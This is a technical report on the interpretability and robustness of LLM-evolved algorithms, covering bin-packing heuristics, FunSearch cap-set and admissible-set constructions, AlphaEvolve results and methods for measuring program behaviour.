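| Heuristic | Instances | BestFit | Original constants | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | OR1 | 5.81 | 5.30 | 5.71 |
| c12 | OR2 | 6.06 | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| c12 | OR3 | 5.37 | 3.11 | 5.54 |
| c12 | OR4 | 4.94 | 2.47 | 5.16 |
| c14 | Weibull 5k | 4.14 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EoH heuristic | Weibull 5k | 4.14 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

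c14 and the EoH heuristic hardly changed, which suggests that their performance comes mainly from the form of their formulas. c12 lost almost its entire lead over BestFit. That makes sense, because its thresholds and scores are all it has. A likely reason why irace spoiled them is that c12 saves only about a quarter of a bin on a list of 120 items. If the five tuning lists were that short, the thresholds were worth about one bin in total, and chance could easily hide that.

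Sim and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are so specialised that "no amount of tuning can address this". The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because irace tuned the heuristics only on data from the training distributions and so didn't select constants that suit other data. Testing the claim would require tuning the heuristics on the datasets where they fail. The success of the retuned AB-heuristics suggests that much of c12's specialisation comes from its constants.

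Even c14 might respond to tuning. If the main term used a fourth power instead of a square, the condition above could hold for the Schwerin items, because 200⁴ is larger than 150⁴ + 150⁴. c14 would then begin to share bins. The exponent 4 was within the range that irace searched, but the resulting heuristic might still not be good.

### Instances that one heuristic wins

Sim and colleagues then evolved instances to suit the heuristics. They drew item sizes uniformly between 20 and 100 and used an evolutionary algorithm to reorder the items until the chosen heuristic used fewer bins than all nine others. They collected 100 such lists for each heuristic except NextFit, for which they found none. They found 100 even for c14, which won only one instance in the benchmark, so the existence of lists that suit a heuristic does not show how common they are.

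To see whether different heuristics win on different kinds of lists, the researchers treated each list as a time series, computed 209 features, selected ten and used these to project the lists onto a two-dimensional map. The lists won by evolved heuristics are fairly well separated from those won by hand-made ones, with some overlap in the middle. The lists won by c12 lie in the same region as those won by BestFit, while those won by c14, EoC and the EoH heuristic each lie in a separate region.

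The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection method is designed to favour views in which performance changes steadily across the map. Its two axes, which combine ten statistical features, also don't provide a rule for predicting the winner. Two later systems address parts of this problem. *Beyond Average Performance* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups instances by how well various algorithms score on them, without using features. This avoids choosing the wrong features, but doesn't show what the instances in a group have in common. *MOSAIC* (2026) evolves instances that separate two heuristics, then trains a decision tree to describe where each one wins. The tree gives conditions that a person can check, though only in terms of the features it receives.

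The 900 evolved lists also show how badly a heuristic loses when it loses. Sim and colleagues ran each heuristic on the 800 lists won by others and counted how often it came close to the winner's number of bins:

| Heuristic | Within 10% | Within 5% | Within 2% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 28% |
| c12 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 20% |
| BestFit | 100% | 100% | 53% | 12% |
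| EoC | 100% | 97% | 45% | 10% |
| EoH heuristic | 83% | 24% | 5% | 1% |
| c14 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2% column is a better guide than the last column. A losing heuristic uses at least one more bin than the winner, so it can be within 1% only if the winner used 100 bins or more.

FS2 does best on the evolved lists but poorly in the benchmark. Sim and colleagues point out that all the evolved lists have the item sizes on which FS2 and c12 were trained. Both programs do well on unusual orders of familiar items, which is a much easier test than unfamiliar sizes. c14 was trained on other sizes, and it fails on the evolved lists as well.

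### Searching for bad cases

A benchmark contains only the instances that someone has collected, but one can also search directly for inputs on which a heuristic does badly. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses FunSearch to do this for a randomised version of BestFit. For FirstFit, an existing tool called MetaOpt finds a list of four items that take up 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. FirstFit puts the first two together and needs three bins, while the optimum is two.

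A single bad list doesn't show which other lists cause the same trouble. Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain*, extend such tools in four steps:

1. Find one bad input and sample the inputs around it, extending the area in each direction as long as many of the samples are bad.
2. Train a regression tree on the samples to draw the boundary of the region more precisely.
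3. Check statistically that inputs inside the region are worse than those just outside it, then exclude the region and search for another.
4. Run the heuristic and an optimal solver on samples from the region and map the decisions on which they differ.

The fourth step resembles the item-by-item comparison of c14 with WorstFit, but compares the heuristic with the optimum. In the FirstFit example, the map shows a large item going into the first bin, which forces the last item to go elsewhere as well. Producing the map took 3,000 samples and 20 minutes for four items and three bins. A further step, to work out which properties make inputs bad in general, is only a proposal.

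XPlain also needs a model of the heuristic, which a person has to write in a special language. This should be fairly easy for c12, because its rules are simple comparisons. The language can represent any linear or mixed-integer problem, but modeling c14 would need some workaround, because it squares remaining capacities and divides by the item size.

This requirement also limits the use of bad cases during an evolutionary search. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a Microsoft heuristic that routes network traffic by sending small demands along their shortest paths and then routing the rest optimally. Their system, Robusta, splits the bad inputs into regions, asks a language model to suggest a fix for each, and evolves a separate heuristic per region. On 1,500 held-out inputs, Robusta's largest gap to the optimum was 0.5%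 of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for FunSearch.

However, the bad inputs were bad for the original heuristic. Karimi and colleagues could not search for new bad inputs as the programs changed, because the language models failed to produce the mathematical models needed for the search and no existing explanation tool could analyse the generated code. The 0.5% therefore shows that Robusta removed the old weaknesses, but the new heuristics may have others.

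For online bin packing, *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) runs the heuristic directly, so it doesn't need a model. It evolves programs from five Weibull instances. Every five generations, a separate search without a language model looks for item sizes, within a set distance of the training data, on which the current best program does badly, and adds the worst case to the training set. Liu, Figalli and colleagues tested the evolved programs on 60 datasets with five other size distributions, capacities from 100 to 400 and up to 10,000 items.

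Without any such protection, a program from a new EoH run with GPT-5-mini (not the formula analysed earlier) averaged about 5.5% excess bins, against 2.1% for BestFit. RAISE's program averaged 1.95%, or 3.60% when the researchers left out the search for bad cases. So the method prevents most of the loss in performance, but on average it beats BestFit only slightly. On lists of 1,000 items, BestFit is still better at three of the four capacities. The results also depend on the allowed distance. At capacity 200 with 5,000 items, RAISE beat BestFit at only two of the four distances the researchers tried, and the published averages use the better of those two.

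Liu, Figalli and colleagues explain their program's robustness from its code, which scores bins using ratios such as the item size divided by the bin's remaining capacity. The program should therefore behave the same way at every capacity, unlike a rule that uses absolute leftover space. They did not test this by changing the program, and the code only partly supports it, because one line subtracts 0.002 times the absolute leftover space. A comment calls this a small tie-breaker, but for an item a quarter of the bin's size, it lowers an empty bin's score by 0.15 at capacity 100 and by 0.6 at capacity 400, which is as much as some of the main terms contribute. Multiplying all sizes and capacities by four and counting how many choices change would show whether this matters.

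## Programs whose code led to new mathematics

Researchers can prove a few things about c14's single choices from its code, but nobody has worked out from the code how many bins the program will save. Reading other evolved programs has been much more useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch on a problem in pure mathematics, where the code led them to an explicit construction and to a symmetry that improved their later searches. Another group used FunSearch to study BestFit and derived a theorem from one of the resulting programs.

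### The 512-point cap set

A cap set in n dimensions is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and coordinates are added modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 02 would create a line, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 00. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for up to six dimensions, and in six it is 112.

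FunSearch builds cap sets with a greedy skeleton. The evolved priority function scores every point, and the skeleton goes through the points from highest score to lowest, adding each one that doesn't complete a line. In eight dimensions, the best program found a set of 512 points. The previous record was 496, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). Only four of 140 runs found a set of 512.

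In the code, a point's score depends on whether it has the same entry at matching positions counted from the start and the end, which was a clue to the structure of this set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this reflection to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction that gives the 512 points without a greedy search. They also noticed similarities to the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions.

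A construction doesn't explain why the set is so large. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) write that they have no satisfying story about its size and that "it is possible that no such story exists". Jordan Ellenberg also co-wrote the FunSearch paper, so he had good reason to look for one.

Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, has since explained much of this by showing that the 512 points are, after a change of coordinates, an enlarged Hill cap. Reversing the signs of the last two coordinates, which swaps 1 and 2, maps the Hill cap to itself. This leaves 16 of its points unchanged and pairs up the other 96. Holden replaces these two coordinates with four and makes eight new points from each unchanged point and eight from each pair, for a total of 8 × (16 + 48) = 512.

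Combining every point of the Hill cap with every point of the four-point set above also gives a cap set in eight dimensions, but with only 448 points. The 512-point set has 64 more because each of the 16 unchanged points yields eight new points instead of four. The same method turns a known 236-point set in seven dimensions into a 1,104-point set in nine, where the previous record was 1,082.

Holden's explanation starts from the classical cap sets, not the priority function. He confirmed the match by evaluating the published construction on all 6,561 points of the space, though a list of the set's 512 points would also have worked. So the code helped with the construction, but the later explanation depended mostly on having the set itself.

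### A symmetry that narrowed the search

The admissible sets are a stronger case for reading code. They concern the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. If that set has N points, the capacity is the highest value that N^(1/n) reaches or approaches as n varies. Before FunSearch, the best lower bound was 2.2180, from Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), and the upper bound was about 2.756. The 512-point set doesn't improve the lower bound, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.18.

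Tyrrell's bound uses an admissible set, which is a kind of plan for combining small cap sets into large ones. It consists of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that meet three conditions:

- Every string has the same number w of nonzero digits.
- No two strings have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions.
- For any three strings, there is a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or where two are 0 and one is not.

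FunSearch found a set of 792 strings, the largest possible size for n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program and saw that it handled the twelve positions in four groups of three: 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11. They checked the finished set and found that rotating the digits within any group leaves the set unchanged. For example, if a string in the set has 1, 0 and 2 at positions 0, 4 and 8, the set also contains the string with 2, 1 and 0 there and the same digits elsewhere.

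The check was necessary because a symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric result. After the greedy skeleton accepts one of two strings with equal scores, it may have to reject the other.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues next restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. A string and its rotations, up to 81 strings when n = 12, had to be included or excluded together, which left far fewer sets to consider and made longer strings manageable. The restricted search found a full-size set with n = 15 and w = 10, which gives a bound of 2.2194, and then a partial set of 237,984 strings with n = 24 and w = 17, which gives 2.2202. The total improvement over Tyrrell's bound was 0.0022, of which 0.0018 came after the researchers had read the code.

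Someone could also have found the symmetry without seeing the program, by testing the 792 strings with a computer. But they would have had to think of running that test, and the code suggested exactly which positions to rotate.

Other researchers could use the symmetry without FunSearch's program. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, used a different system to search for symmetric sets and raised the bound to 2.2203 with n = 27 and w = 19. For the cap set problem, they also prompted the language model to consider matching positions from the start and the end, the feature that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed in the code for the 512-point set. Zhai and colleagues report that such hints help the search a great deal.

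The symmetry makes a known method more efficient, but Tyrrell calculated that combining admissible sets with his six-dimensional cap sets could give a lower bound of at most about 2.233, even if every conceivable admissible set existed. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) gives the current record, which is above 2.2292. This much larger improvement came from allowing building blocks that contain lines, which the admissible-set method rules out.

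### Simplifying a program by deletion

Henri Nikoleit, Ankit Anand and their co-authors made reading part of the search procedure in *The Art of Being Difficult*, the January 2026 paper that used FunSearch to find inputs on which known algorithms do badly. They call their method Co-FunSearch, short for Collaborative FunSearch:

1. Run FunSearch and read the programs with the highest scores.
2. Delete every part whose removal doesn't lower the score.
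3. Simplify what remains, for example by replacing a list of different numbers with copies of their average.
4. Try to prove a general result, or give the simplified program back to FunSearch for further improvement.

In the bin-packing case, the goal was to find a list of items for which BestFit uses more bins than necessary, even if the items arrive in random order. The score was BestFit's average number of bins over 10,000 shuffles, divided by the optimal number. The best program started with items of size 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 and bins of capacity 1. It then split the 0.8 into seven items of 0.114 and the 0.4 into five of 0.08. The resulting list scored 1.4978.

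Nikoleit and colleagues removed the 0.2 and the 0.6 and made each group of equal items fill a bin by itself. One result was a list with six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. The optimal packing uses two full bins, one for each size. A bin with both sizes can't be completely full, so BestFit needs a third bin once it mixes them.

BestFit almost always mixes the two sizes. The first six items always fit into one bin, so BestFit puts them all there. It uses only two bins in total if those six are all the same size, and three otherwise. Of the 1,716 equally likely choices of six items from the 13, only eight contain a single size: one with all the items of size 1/6, and seven with six of the seven items of size 1/7. BestFit therefore uses three bins in all but about one shuffle in 215.

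The same argument works for m items of size 1/m and m + 1 items of size 1/(m + 1). The exact chances below come from extending this count and are not in the paper:

| m | Chance that BestFit needs only two bins | Average bins divided by the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in 5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 1.4286 |
| 4 | 1 in 21 | 1.4762 |
| 6 | about 1 in 215 | 1.4977 |
| 10 | 1 in 29,393 | 1.49998 |

As m grows, the ratio approaches 1.5, which proves that BestFit's worst-case ratio in random order is at least 1.5. The best earlier lower bound was 1.3, and an older theorem gives an upper bound of 1.7. But the optimum in this family is always two bins, so the result doesn't apply to the version of the problem limited to instances that need many bins. Nikoleit and colleagues also tried that version but didn't find an interpretable improvement.

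They also ran a local search that adjusts the item sizes directly, without using programs. It reached 1.478, close to FunSearch's score, but its list contained 13 different sizes from 0.003 to 0.540, with no apparent pattern to generalise. The repeated sizes in FunSearch's list would have been visible even without the code. FunSearch helped by producing a structured list, which is easier to do by writing a program than by adjusting numbers one at a time.

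Nikoleit and colleagues report three more results:

- **Knapsack.** The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. In earlier examples, an intermediate list was at most a small constant factor longer than the final one. FunSearch found a case with a factor of about 647. The researchers then replaced most of its numbers with powers of two and proved that the factor can grow faster than any polynomial. The algorithm's running time is therefore not always polynomial in the size of its input and output.
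- **Clustering.** A hierarchical clustering forms larger groups only by merging smaller ones. For a standard cost measure called k-median, Nikoleit and colleagues proved that this restriction can raise the cost by a factor of at least 1.618, the golden ratio. No lower bound above 1 was known. FunSearch's program contained many points with weights of up to 10¹⁵, but the edited version needs only the origin, one point on each axis and one very heavy point.
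- **Gasoline.** This problem asks how to place fuel canisters around a circular route so that a small tank is enough. One algorithm for it was conjectured to stay within a factor of two of the optimum. FunSearch's examples reach 4.65, which disproves the conjecture, but there is no proof that the factor keeps growing on larger examples.

Nikoleit and colleagues write that some high-scoring programs relied on hard-coded constants and "offer little insight". When FunSearch started from a list of fixed numbers, it mostly produced other fixed numbers and didn't add loops or formulas. People who want readable code may therefore have to start the search from a program that already has some structure.

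### From small cases to every power of two

Ellenberg and colleagues found it even easier to interpret a program from AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system that also evolves code with language models. They were studying the Bruhat order on permutations, in which one permutation lies below another if a series of swaps turns the first into the second and each swap increases the number of pairs in the wrong order. They wanted to find two permutations such that everything between them forms a hypercube of the highest possible dimension. A hypercube here has the same order structure as the subsets of a set.

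The pattern the researchers found reverses binary digits. For eight numbers, the lower permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The number 1, or 001 in binary, becomes 100, which is 4. The upper permutation is the same list backwards. AlphaEvolve had tested only small cases, but within a few days the researchers understood why the pattern worked, and they proved that it works for every power of two. For 1,024 numbers, it gives a hypercube of dimension 5,120, compared with 1,534 from the earlier general construction. No hypercube for that many numbers can have more than twice the new dimension.

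They call this program "highly interpretable" and contrast it with the 512-point cap set. They think the small improvements such systems make on well-studied problems are typically hard to interpret. Much less had been written about the new problem, so a simple pattern may have been easier to find.

### Constructions and decision rules

These programs were more rewarding than c14 partly because they produce an object, while c14 makes decisions. This comparison isn't in the papers, so what follows is this report's analysis of their results.

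A computer can check whether the 512 points a program produces form a cap set, however obscure the program is. It takes each of the 130,816 pairs, works out the third point on the line through them, and checks that this point isn't in the set. No comparable check can settle how good c14 is, because its performance is an average over random lists.

If a shortened program still produces a valid 512-point set, the deleted code was not needed to produce it. But a shortened packing rule that uses no more bins on the training lists may still make different choices and do worse on other lists.

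An object is also easier to generalise than a rule. In the list with six and seven equal items, it's natural to replace 6 and 7 with m and m + 1, and the same short argument then covers every case. There is no such obvious step for c14. Even if someone replaced its exponents with variables, they would still have to find out how the new rule fills its bins over thousands of items.

People can also study the object a program produces without reading the program, as Holden did with the cap set. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians judged a search's progress mostly from scores, constructions and pictures of the constructions, because reading programs of more than 1,000 lines took too long.

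The distinction has exceptions. c12 is a decision rule, and its three zones follow directly from its code. Mathematicians can prove results about a packing rule's average waste, as Csirik and colleagues did for the sum-of-squares rule. A valid construction can also remain unexplained, as the 512-point set did for almost three years.

### What "interpretable" means

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the FunSearch team, disagree with Herrmann and Pallez partly over the meaning of a word. The FunSearch team compares a program with a list of numbers. For their largest admissible set, the list would have 237,984 strings, while the program has only a few lines, so the program is clearly easier to read by that comparison.

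It's less clear what the list of numbers would be for bin packing. The closest equivalent is a score table like those of Özcan and Parkes, where a reader can look up any bin's score for any item. c14 is far shorter than such a table, but its choices are harder to predict. So even the modest claim that a program is easier to read and understand than a list of numbers is doubtful for c14.

Herrmann and Pallez apply their stricter test of prediction and also want readers to understand a program's behaviour well enough to produce new knowledge. They conclude that c14 isn't interpretable in this sense or in the FunSearch team's sense. Their experiments support the first conclusion but don't establish the second, because they never compare c14 with a list of numbers.

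A program can meet the first standard and fail the second, so the conflict is about usefulness. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also write that interpretable programs enable "feedback loops between domain experts and FunSearch". Herrmann and Pallez got little help from the code for c14, but the feedback loop worked as described for the admissible sets. There, the researchers saw a pattern in the code, confirmed it, restricted the search and got a better bound.

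Herrmann and Pallez examine only bin packing, so their evidence doesn't count against the cap set results. They say that a clear improvement on the best published results for a significant, well-established problem would convince them that such systems can contribute theoretical insight. The cap set results meet both conditions. But they don't make c14 easier to understand, and they give no reason to assume that the next evolved packing rule will be easier to understand either.

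The admissible-set program also shows that readers can learn something new from code without being able to predict its output. Romera-Paredes and colleagues learned by running the program that it produces all 792 strings, and nothing suggests that a reader could have predicted this from the code. But the code led them to a symmetry that they could describe without it and that Zhai and colleagues later used. The program therefore probably fails if interpretability requires predicting the result, but passes if it requires learning something reusable. Even by the second standard, c14, whose threshold came from an experiment, fails.

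## Measuring behaviour when programs are long or numerous

Everything researchers have learned about c12, c14 and the EoH heuristic required manual analysis. Someone had to solve an inequality, pick the item sizes for a plot, or think to compare a heuristic with WorstFit. That is practical for three short programs, but the searches described below each evaluate between 90 and 10,000 candidates. Comparing every pair among 1,000 programs would take 499,500 comparisons.

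The programs are also getting longer. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, has a default limit of 10,000 characters per program, or about 250 lines. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) kept that limit when they used OpenEvolve as a baseline in *AgenticEvolve*. AlphaEvolve's own programs can exceed 1,000 lines. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents edit entire solvers, which have no single score to plot against a bin's remaining capacity. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how programs behave instead of reading their code.

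### Measuring the code

The measurements that need the least computation use only a program's text. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) converts each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its operations nest, and computes 26 features, such as the depth of the tree, the length of the code and the number of separate paths through it. In the resulting graph, each program is a point and an arrow leads from each parent to its offspring, showing how the code changes during a search.

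They applied this to online bin packing, to the travelling salesperson problem (finding a short round trip through a set of cities), and to black-box optimisation, where a program looks for the minimum of a function without knowing its formula. More complex programs tended to score better in bin packing and black-box optimisation, and worse on the travelling salesperson problem. Even within black-box optimisation, programs with deeper nesting tended to score better when GPT-4-Turbo wrote them and worse when GPT-4o did.

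These correlations don't show whether complexity helps or hurts. In many of the searches, the code grew longer over time, and selection tends to raise scores over the same period, so length and scores could rise together without one causing the other.

Syntax-tree features also leave out the values of constants, so a badly tuned program has the same features as a well tuned one, as van Stein and colleagues point out. For c12, these features would miss nearly everything that matters, including the retuning that removed most of its lead over BestFit.

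### Comparing the steps two programs take

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, ignore the text and compare what two programs do on the way to a solution. Their measure, BehaveSim, works as follows:

1. Run both programs on the same instance from the same starting point, and save every partial solution. For a round trip, this is the list of cities visited so far.
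2. Choose a distance between partial solutions. For lists, Zhang and Lu count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the largest possible number.
3. Align the two sequences by dynamic time warping. This keeps the steps in order but can pair one step with several consecutive steps of the other program, and it finds the alignment with the smallest total distance.
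4. Divide that total by the number of steps in the shorter sequence and subtract the result from 1.
5. Average over many instances and starting points.

In a constructed example, four cities lie on a straight road, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 7. One program always picks the nearest unvisited city next, and the other picks the farthest. In Python, the two programs can differ by a single function name, `argmin` or `argmax`.

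| Step | Nearest city | Farthest city | Edits between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | A, D | 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, D, B | 2 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, D, B, C | 2 |

No other alignment has a total below 5 edits. Dividing 5 by 4, the length of a full list, and again by 4, the number of steps, gives 0.31, so the similarity is 0.69. In Zhang and Lu's own test of these two rules, the syntax trees have a similarity of 1.00 and BehaveSim gives 0.70.

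That test covers 30 pairs of programs, which the researchers sorted by whether the text, the behaviour and the final result are alike. These are the average similarities:

| Text | Behaviour | Result | Example | Syntax tree | Same output | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar | different | same | matrix multiplication with the loops in another order | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| similar | different | different | nearest and farthest city | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
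| different | same | same | recursive and iterative bubble sort | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| different | different | same | two different sorting methods | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Syntax trees rank the second row as the most alike, while BehaveSim correctly ranks the third row first. Recording every variable while the program runs doesn't solve the problem, since the three measures of this kind that Zhang and Lu tried all gave the second row at least 0.95, probably because most of what they record has little to do with the solution.

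The perfect score in the third row is unsurprising, because two implementations of the same procedure produce the same partial solutions and BehaveSim has to give them 1.00. The second row averages only three pairs. Two of these are pairs of online bin-packing programs that differ slightly in their constants, and they score 0.90 and 0.59. BehaveSim can thus detect changes in constants that a syntax tree misses, but a pair labelled as different can still score 0.90, so there is no obvious cutoff between "same" and "different".

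### What BehaveSim needs, and what it leaves to the reader

BehaveSim works only for programs that build or improve a solution step by step. Its result also depends on the instances used. Two packing rules may agree on nearly every list whose item sizes are drawn from a Weibull distribution, but disagree on lists where all items have the same size.

For bin packing, one also has to decide how to represent a partial solution. If it is recorded as a list of bin numbers, c14 will look different from a rule that groups the items identically, because c14 leaves the first bin empty and starts with the second. Recording which items share a bin would avoid this.

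BehaveSim also lets each program build its own packing, so one early difference can affect every later comparison. The item-by-item comparison of c14 with WorstFit avoided this problem by isolating single decisions.

Comparing long runs takes a lot of computation, because two packings of 5,000 items contain 25 million pairs of partial solutions. Zhang and Lu suggest keeping only some of the steps. Dropping a few steps has little effect, but their coarsest sampling raised the average for different sorting and shortest-path methods (the last row of the table) from 0.46 to 0.74.

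Zhang and Lu's most useful demonstration compares 30 programs from a search on the travelling salesperson problem. BehaveSim grouped two programs with quite different code. One was supposed to consider how promising each city was for the rest of the trip, but a bug set all those values to zero. The other gave so much weight to distance that its remaining terms hardly mattered. Both therefore went to the nearest city, but Zhang and Lu had to read the code to find out why the two behaved alike. A similarity score can help someone decide which of a thousand programs to read, but it does not explain why those programs behave as they do.

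Zhang and Lu also used BehaveSim inside the search, putting each new program on the island whose programs behaved most like it. With 2,000 evaluations on the travelling salesperson problem, the best program's average gap to the best known routes was 17.4%, compared with 25.2% for ordinary FunSearch. But their version also starts from 100 different programs and sometimes takes parents from two islands. Taking parents from two islands improved results on another task, so the gain can't all be credited to the behavioural measure.

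### Behaviour profiles for thousands of optimisers

Researchers can give each program a profile instead of comparing programs in pairs. Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* for optimisers written by the language model o4-mini. They tested six versions of a search system called LLaMEA, running each version five times with a budget of 100 programs per run, for a total of up to 3,000 programs. Each program had 10,000 attempts to find the lowest point of each of ten functions with five variables.

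The researchers recorded every point a program tried and calculated 11 measures. For one of these, the exploration percentage, they split the points into consecutive batches and divided the average distance between points in each batch by the distance expected for random points, capping the result at 100%. They then averaged the results over all batches. Other measures include the share of attempts that improve on the best point so far and the longest stretch without an improvement.

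The best version of LLaMEA kept one program at a time and alternated between asking the language model to simplify that program and asking it to write a completely new one. Across all versions, good programs usually took small steps and spent much of their time near the best point they had found.

van Stein and colleagues write that this kind of analysis can explain why some programs do better than others. The evidence is weaker than that, because they did not change a program's behaviour to see whether its score would change. Some of the measures are also close to the score itself. The score rewards finding good points early, so a link with fast convergence is no surprise. The success rate is hard to interpret too. The paper includes a fairly low success rate, about 0.1, in the profile of good programs, but also blames a low success rate for the poor results of one LLaMEA version.

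A similar profile for packing programs could be more informative, because the earlier analysis of c14 suggests what to record. It could include the share of perfect fits, the space left after each placement, and how often a program opens a new bin when an existing one has room for the item. These measures would distinguish BestFit from c14, but the last would have been hard to think of without first studying a program that opens bins early.

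### Giving credit to parts of a program

van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, propose to go further and work out how much each part of a program contributes. In their plan, a language model writes programs, tests on many problems attribute the performance to components and settings, and descriptions of the problems show where each component helps. The resulting design rules then guide the next search. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments.

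Its attribution method runs many versions of an algorithm, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to estimate each component's effect. The EoH heuristic has three terms, so one could test all eight combinations. With 20 components there are more than a million, so a fitted model is more practical. Unlike simplification by deletion, which tests whether a program can do without a part, this approach can also show that two parts are useful only together.

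c14 shows why that matters. It would be a very bad heuristic without its last line, but that line doesn't deserve all the credit, because it only works on scores that the other lines produce. Code written freely by a language model also has no ready-made list of components, so someone must first decide where one part ends and the next begins.

Attribution can be useful even when nobody understands the whole program. Lv and colleagues asked four coding agents to improve a strong travelling salesperson solver, which keeps a population of 300 routes. On 21 unseen instances with more than 21,000 cities each, the original solver's routes were on average 2.24% longer than the best known ones. The agents' versions reduced the average gap to between 0.014% and 0.073%.

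However, changing only the population size from 300 to 100 gave 0.0143% on the large instances, and none of the agents' versions did better. All four had beaten this change on the development instances. Someone who read the agents' edits to explain their success on the large instances could therefore credit clever code that wasn't needed.

### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Readable code has practical value when a rule runs in a real system. Google reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In their 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues name interpretability and predictability among the reasons for preferring this rule to a solution from deep reinforcement learning, which would have been a neural network.

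The rule is a form of online packing. Jobs are the items, machines are the bins, and every job needs both processors and memory. A machine with no memory left can't use its free processors, so the goal is to avoid running out of one resource while the other is still available. The published rule takes only a few lines of code. If x is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and y the same share for memory, the machine's score is

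−(x + y + x/y + y/x)

The paper also includes a plot of this score. The following analysis is not in it. The two fractions add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when x and y are equal, so the rule favours machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The terms x and y favour machines with more room. For a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, the scores of four constructed machines are:

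| Free processors | Free memory | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 40 | 32 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |

The rule ranks the third machine first. It ranks the perfect fit in the first row below both roomier machines with the same proportions, so it behaves more like WorstFit than BestFit and lacks c14's preference for perfect fits. The perfect fit ranks above only the last machine, where the job would take half of the free memory but a tenth of the free processors.

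Google's claim is therefore reasonable for individual scores. Each depends on one machine and one job, and a person can work it out quickly, which isn't possible for c14. But Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines, also considers other objectives, so a job doesn't always go to the machine with the highest score. The 0.7% can't be worked out from the formula either, and comes from measurements taken after Google introduced the rule.

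No published behavioural analysis seems to go beyond this. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator on workloads that the search had not used, but they don't print the rule it replaced or report how often the two choose different machines. Google could probably measure this. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a simulator that restores saved states of real clusters, runs the scheduling algorithm and calculates how much work the machines do relative to their capacity. Running both rules on the same saved states would show, item by item, where their choices differ, and running the formula without x and y would show whether the preference for roomy machines contributes anything.

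### Agents that experiment during the search

In all these cases, people study a program after the search has finished. Peng and colleagues' system, AgenticEvolve, has language-model agents run experiments while they are still writing the program. Each of three islands has its own agent, which can run up to ten experiments before it submits a program for scoring. The agent never sees the lists used for scoring, but it knows how they were generated and can make its own.

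One of the tasks is the problem c12 was evolved for. The researchers used three language models, with five runs each, and compared the system with an otherwise identical version without experiments. The table shows average excess bins in percent, with the range across the three models:

| Method | Hidden lists used for scoring | OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| With experiments | 3.4 to 4.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Without experiments | 5.5 to 6.3 | 5.1 to 5.6 |
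| OpenEvolve | 5.5 to 6.1 | 5.0 to 5.5 |
| FunSearch heuristic | 6.10 | 5.30 |
| BestFit | 6.55 | 5.81 |

On an OR1 list, these programs save 0.8 to 1.4 bins compared with BestFit, while the FunSearch heuristic saves about a quarter of a bin. The experiments also made a run several times as expensive, though it still cost less than five dollars. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the version without experiments would do as well if the same amount were spent on more submissions.

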